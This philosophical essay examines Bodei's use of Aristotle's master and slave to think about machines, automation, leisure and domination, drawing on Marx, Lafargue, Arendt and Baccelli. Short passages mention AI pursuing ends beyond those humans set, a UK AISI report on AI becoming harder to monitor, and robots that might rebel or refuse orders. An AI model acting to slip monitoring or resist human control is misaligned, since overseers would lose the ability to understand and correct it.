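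Six pages after the question about the arm, Bodei seems to say that the old pattern is ending. Arces reports his view that 3D printers and machines fitted with sensors tend to close the gap between *logos* (knowing) and *poiesis* (making). Bodei describes this as overcoming the Aristotelian model of the slave's "mere submission" to his lord. A master builder has to explain his plan to the workers who will carry it out, whereas a 3D printer turns a digital design directly into an object, without an assistant who has to understand an order. Bodei mentions that Adrian Bowyer, who invented an open-source 3D printer in 2005, hoped such printers would let the proletariat take back the means of production.

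The two passages are hard to combine. If machines can both plan and make things, they don't need a human arm. Page 298 makes most sense for machines that decide well but still depend on people to lift, carry and deliver. As their sensors and mechanical arms improve, people would more likely become workers whom nobody needs than the machines' slaves. It is also odd to describe a sensor-equipped machine as a complete break with Aristotle. In the shuttle passage, the tool that makes slaves unnecessary either obeys or *anticipates* its user's will. A machine that detects and corrects a fault before anyone complains partly meets that condition.

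Aristotle's account of master and slave is therefore a fairly loose template for Bodei's history. It supplies two roles, directing and executing, which different people or things can fill. Slaves, factory workers and machines have all done the executing, and on page 298 human beings in general might join them. But what keeps them in that role varies a great deal. Bodei takes up Elias Canetti's idea, which Borsari discusses, that a command gets its force from a threat of death and stays like a thorn in the flesh of whoever receives it. This describes a slave's obedience well, but it doesn't fit a machine such as a printer, which has no life to fear for and is left with no thorn. The template helps identify who directs and who executes in a given arrangement, but it gives no reason to expect that the two will change places.

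### A master without consciousness

To fill the master's role, a machine would need ends of its own as well as skill. Aristotle's master decides what the household's work is for, and a machine that solves only the problems people set it is still a tool. On page 316, as quoted by Baccelli, Bodei considers that artificial intelligence might go beyond the ends humans assign to it and act by a logic of its own, which has become unfathomable to us. The craftsmen described in the *Mechanica* hid the principle of their devices so that spectators saw only the marvel, but they understood their devices, whereas nobody understands the machines Bodei imagines.

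*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), raises a milder and more practical form of this worry. It reports that several properties that let people monitor advanced AI systems are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute had expected. This supports Bodei's concern that people may lose track of what machines are doing, but a system can be hard to monitor without its logic being unfathomable in principle.

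On the next page Bodei says that humans still relate to one another better than machines do, that their ideas and emotions have countless shades, and that their strength may even lie in being ambiguous and imperfect. Above all, he says, humans are conscious, while machines have knowledge only as blind thoughts. Whether or not he is right about machines, on this view they are strange candidates for mastery. Aristotle's slave is a tool for living, and the life he serves is his master's. A machine without consciousness has no life that could go well or badly, so a human who worked as its arm would not make its life any better.

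The work would still benefit somebody, most likely the people who own the machine or set its rules. Bodei asks how anyone can stop the knowledge that gives power from collecting at the top of society, and according to the synopsis by Sapienza University of Rome, he warns that a few people hold the secret rules by which computers process everyone's data. In that case the machine would be closer to an overseer than to a master, and the person obeying it, much like the factory worker, would take orders from a *despotes* he never sees.

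## Would self-acting tools end servitude? Bodei, Lafargue, Arendt and Baccelli

Karl Marx and his son-in-law Paul Lafargue, both nineteenth-century socialists, quoted the shuttle passage when they wrote about the owners of machines. Marx used it in *Capital Volume One* (1867) to point out how odd it was that machinery had lengthened the working day. Lafargue used it in *The Right To Be Lazy* (1880) to argue that machines could free people from working for hire. Bodei shares some of Lafargue's hope and much of Marx's suspicion.

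### Aristotle's dream in the cotton mill

Lafargue collects passages in which ancient writers despise paid work, such as Cicero's remark that anyone who sells his labour joins the ranks of slaves. He forgives these writers for accepting slavery. He argues that citizens had to fight wars and run the city, and that the trades were too clumsy to leave a craftsman time for either. Steam-driven machines had since removed that excuse. "Aristotle's dream is our reality," he writes, and he calls the machine a god who will redeem people from hired labour and give them leisure. In his view, the leisure was for the moment going to rich families like the Rothschilds, because the thinkers of capitalism were as blind about wages as Aristotle had been about slavery.

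This deals only with Aristotle's argument from need, not his argument from nature. Lafargue also exaggerates, since a power loom in 1880 still needed someone to load the yarn and tie broken threads.

Marx sets the passage beside a poem by Antipater, a Greek of Cicero's time who greeted the water mill as the liberator of slave women. He says, with heavy irony, that these heathens did not understand that machinery is "the surest means of lengthening the working-day". In his theory, the employer profits from surplus labour, the hours employees work beyond those needed to earn their own keep. If 24 men each do one hour of surplus labour in a twelve-hour day, the employer gets 24 hours of it. If a machine lets him dismiss 22 of them, the remaining two work only 24 hours in total, so they could provide the same surplus only by working for nothing. He therefore lengthens their working day, while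 the men he dismissed compete for jobs and have to take what he offers.

Most economists now reject the theory that profit comes only from labour. But an expensive machine earns nothing while idle, which gives an employer a simpler reason to lengthen the working day.

The evidence from the mills is stronger than the theory. Marx quotes Lord Ashley, who told the House of Commons in 1844 that a spinner following his machines had walked eight miles a day in 1815 and twenty by 1832. Also in 1844, Robert Gardner cut the day at his two Preston factories from twelve hours to eleven. After about a year, he was getting the same output at the same cost, and his workers were earning as much as before. They worked more steadily, and he ran some of the machines slightly faster. Nobody had needed the twelfth hour to make the cloth, but most owners gave it up only when Parliament, under pressure from workers,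 passed the Ten Hours Act of 1847.

Marx also calls machinery the most powerful instrument for *shortening* labour time, so he and Lafargue largely agree about what machines can do. Marx describes what happens when employers own the machines and hire people to tend them, whereas Lafargue looks forward to a time when nobody works for hire.

### Needs that return every morning

The political philosopher Hannah Arendt, in *The Human Condition* (1958), doubts that free time would make people free, even if machines gave it to everyone. She distinguishes labour from work. Labour serves the needs of the body, and people use up its products almost at once, so it has to begin again the next day. Work makes things that last, such as tables. She thinks self-moving shuttles would let a master craftsman do without assistants but would not let a household do without slaves, because slaves serve the needs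 of life, which never end. She argues that even a hundred kitchen gadgets and "half a dozen robots in the cellar" could not fully replace one servant.

Aristotle wrote that masters would have no need of slaves if tools could work by themselves, and Marx and Lafargue both quote him saying so. Arendt's version is not what he wrote. She takes it from the lines that follow, where he calls the slave a tool for action and not for production. This removes the mismatch between the shuttle and the slave who makes the beds, but only because she drops half of the sentence about shuttles.

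Her argument is also doubtful as a claim about machines, because a tool doesn't have to be alive to serve a need that keeps returning. Hector imagined Andromache carrying water for another woman's household. The pipes that Crates' character looked forward to now carry water into many homes, although people need it as often as ever.

This objection does not refute Arendt's wider point about necessity. Better tools have made labour lighter, but people still have to eat, and Arendt thinks that comfort makes this necessity harder to notice. In a slave society, the slaves' lives were a daily reminder of necessity. She argues that people cannot be free unless they know that they are subject to it, because freedom comes from trying to escape necessity, which they never fully manage to do.

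Arendt expected automation to empty the factories within a few decades, and the prospect alarmed her. She thought modern people had come to treat nearly every activity as a way of making a living, and so no longer knew what they would do with freedom from labour. She feared they would become "a society of laborers without labor" and spend their spare time consuming. Greek leisure (*schole*), by contrast, was a deliberate abstention from both labouring and consuming, and it went with a frugal life.

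Arendt goes too far when she says that labourers *never* spend their spare time on anything but consumption. Mill workers used what little spare time they had to campaign for shorter hours. She is more careful about how much free time people have had. She cites an estimate that the Middle Ages had 141 official holidays a year, and argues that today's working hours look short mainly because the early factories made the working day so long. The figure overstates medieval leisure, since cows still had to be milked on holidays. Even so, if need alone decided how long people worked, hours should have fallen as tools improved, but in the early factories they rose.

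### Enough for everyone

Bodei tests the link between need and domination with a thought experiment (p. 211 of the Italian edition), which Borsari describes. He imagines that machines meet everyone's subsistence needs, so that people no longer have to risk their lives to rise above an animal existence, and asks whether anything would still force them to fight one another over scarce resources. Bodei thinks the instinct of self-preservation makes people aggressive, and that a society could weaken the instinct's hold by making them more secure. It would have to meet their basic needs step by step, including the need for meaning. He treats complete security as a limit that people can approach but not reach.

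The experiment belongs to Bodei's case for hospitable reason. In his account, *logos* in Greece was long allied with war. People dreaded falling back into a wild state, and this dread supported a hierarchy in which some must command and others must only obey. Such reason resembles a fortress on permanent alert for barbarians, and people discredit it when they use it to exclude, humiliate and exploit anyone who does not conform. Borrowing from psychoanalysis, Bodei suggests that people who accepted what they had repressed could put the energy they now devote to defence to better use and would be freer to listen to others. He cites Bertrand Russell's warning that truth is partial and provisional, which gives people a reason to consider more points of view. Arces notices how insistently Bodei proposes the experiment and suspects that he has some confidence in it.

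But plenty would not by itself produce hospitality, and Bodei's chapter on Hegel helps explain why. Hegel's two minds fight for recognition rather than material goods. Bodei calls this a "desire for desire", because each wants to matter to the other, and he connects it with the French thinker René Girard's idea that people learn from one another what to want. However much bread machines produce, not everyone can rank first. Nor could a machine without consciousness give a master the recognition he wants from other people. Mnason the Phocian, for instance, bought a thousand slaves, presumably far more than his housework required.

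Bodei mentions meaning, so he knows that food is not enough, but it is much less clear how machines would supply meaning. Abundance would still weaken domination in one important way, because people who can eat without a master's permission can leave him. That depends on their having food by right. If a few people owned the machines that fed everybody, the rest would depend on those owners for food, as Aristotle's slave depended on his master.

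### Who gets the freed hours?

Baccelli makes ownership and power central in a talk he gave in September 2020. He begins with the Italian philosopher Giovanni Mari, who hopes for freedom within work. In Mari's "smart factory", networked machines turn a worker's instructions directly into objects, so that saying something becomes a way of making it. Mari argues that because the firm's profits depend on the worker's creativity and sense of responsibility, it cannot supervise him too closely without damaging both. He admits that this freedom will not come about by itself, because algorithms that monitor and evaluate workers in real time take it away.

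Baccelli thinks Mari is right to look at what happens inside the workplace, but finds his picture a little utopian because it leaves out delivery riders, warehouse workers and immigrant farm labourers. During the pandemic, university teachers like Baccelli could work from home, while other people had to keep hospitals, warehouses and slaughterhouses running. Even in the smart factory, an employer could use talk of responsibility to get workers to accept exploitation. Baccelli fears that Arendt's "regressive utopia" will come about "with the machines and with the slaves", so that some people enjoy liberated work and others do servile work. Rigotti ends her review of Bodei by describing a similar world, split between the bored rich and the desperate, enslaved poor.

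The phrase "regressive utopia" is a little unfair to Arendt. Baccelli quotes her as writing that only the use of servants can remove the burden of biological life. But she also counts the emancipation of the labouring classes as progress towards non-violence, and she describes the servitude on which Greek freedom depended without proposing to restore it. Baccelli uses "slaves" figuratively, for people whose work is so insecure and unprotected that they live in a servile condition in practice. The danger he describes doesn't depend on calling them slaves, because machines could spread without reducing the number of people who have to take whatever work they can get.

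Bodei has much the same worry about knowledge and power concentrating at the top of society. In his thought experiment, he sets this worry aside by supposing that machines already meet everyone's needs. The experiment can help show whether scarcity causes domination, but not how people without power would get a share of what the machines produce.

Even a fair share would leave the problem Bodei raises on page 361. Hegel and Goethe thought that people grow by struggling with painful obstacles, and Bodei asks what will happen to people's autonomy and identity when they no longer shape themselves through the hard discipline of work. In Hegel's story, the servant develops because he works on things, while the lord only enjoys what the servant has made. If machines did all the work, everyone would be in the lord's position. This worry is serious for work like a potter's or a surgeon's, but less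 so for the assembly line that Simone Weil described. People can also discipline themselves by learning the violin or bringing up children.

Bodei's suggestions for using free time are modest. According to Rigotti, he recommends simple exercises for putting the mind back together, and wants people to value silence, darkness and a simple life. He compares a personality to a ship's cable, which is stronger the more threads a person weaves into it. This use of free time is closer to *schole* than to the consumption Arendt dreaded. But it requires free hours and a secure income, and Bodei concedes that he is describing the future of "at least" the more fortunate parts of the planet.

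It is hard to predict how many hours of work machines will free. Bodei cites forecasts that they will replace anywhere from 5% to 47% of jobs. Even an accurate count of lost jobs would not measure domination, since a slave economy could have had no unemployment. A fall in working hours could mean that people have gained the leisure Lafargue advocated, or that they have joined the surplus workers Marx described. To tell which, we would need to know who receives the income from the machines and whether the people who still work can refuse an order without going hungry.

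Baccelli discusses several remedies, including a European wealth tax and a greater say for workers in how firms are run, but doubts that good proposals will succeed without people to fight for them. The old factory brought workers together in one building and gave them similar jobs. Workers today are scattered, and even those who share a building may work for different companies on different contracts. He thinks unions and parties have to bring them together again, and asks whether digital networks could help, as the struggles of warehouse and delivery workers suggest. The history of the Ten Hours Act gives his view some support, because workers still had to fight for a shorter day after Gardner's mills had shown that an hour of their work was unnecessary.

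### Can a machine be a slave?

Aristotle's condition also assumes that a tool could take the slave's place. Paul Dumouchel and Luisa Damiano, who write about social robots, make this harder to accept. They think slaves differ from machines because slaves can break off a task and respond to whatever else is happening, as Simonetti explains in *Vivere con i robot* (2020), a review of their book of the same name. This is also why attempts to control slaves completely are always less stable than attempts to control machines, since a slave who can drop the laundry to pull a child out of a pond can also drop it and run away.

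Aristotle's master wants the first ability without the second. Dumouchel and Damiano find a similar conflict today in people's desire for robots that can act without constant supervision but are not free to choose what to do.

Their example is a military robot with built-in rules that it cannot break. The roboticist Ronald Arkin sees an advantage in such a machine because rage or panic could never drive it to commit an atrocity. Dumouchel and Damiano answer that it could not feel compassion either. Simonetti adds that the robot would only conform to a morality other people had chosen for it, without having agreed to their rules or recognised them as right. A slave ordered to kill can at least refuse, though he may be killed for refusing.

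The owner of a machine that cannot refuse controls it without dominating it, much as a pilot controls a rudder. Such a machine could do a slave's work, but its owner would not be a master in the sense that a slaveholder was. If the machine can refuse, its owner faces the same problem the slaveholder did, and Rigotti's question whether the new "tool-slaves" will rebel becomes a practical one.

There is also a moral objection to calling machines slaves. Fussi stresses that slaves were rational beings, and she describes how owners could rape slave women whenever they liked and make them bear children to increase the supply of unpaid labour. These were wrongs done to people. If Bodei is right that machines lack consciousness, a machine cannot be wronged, so giving it a slave's work would remove one victim without creating another. That is a strong point in Lafargue's favour, even if his machines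 did not bring the leisure he promised.

The argument would fail for a conscious machine. Arces reports that Bodei goes on from artificial intelligence to machine consciousness and recalls the laws of robotics in Isaac Asimov's fiction, three from a 1942 story and a fourth from 1985. One of these laws requires robots to obey human beings. Such a law is a safety device in a machine that feels nothing, but it would be a form of slavery for one that could suffer and want something else, because the machine could not even try to escape.
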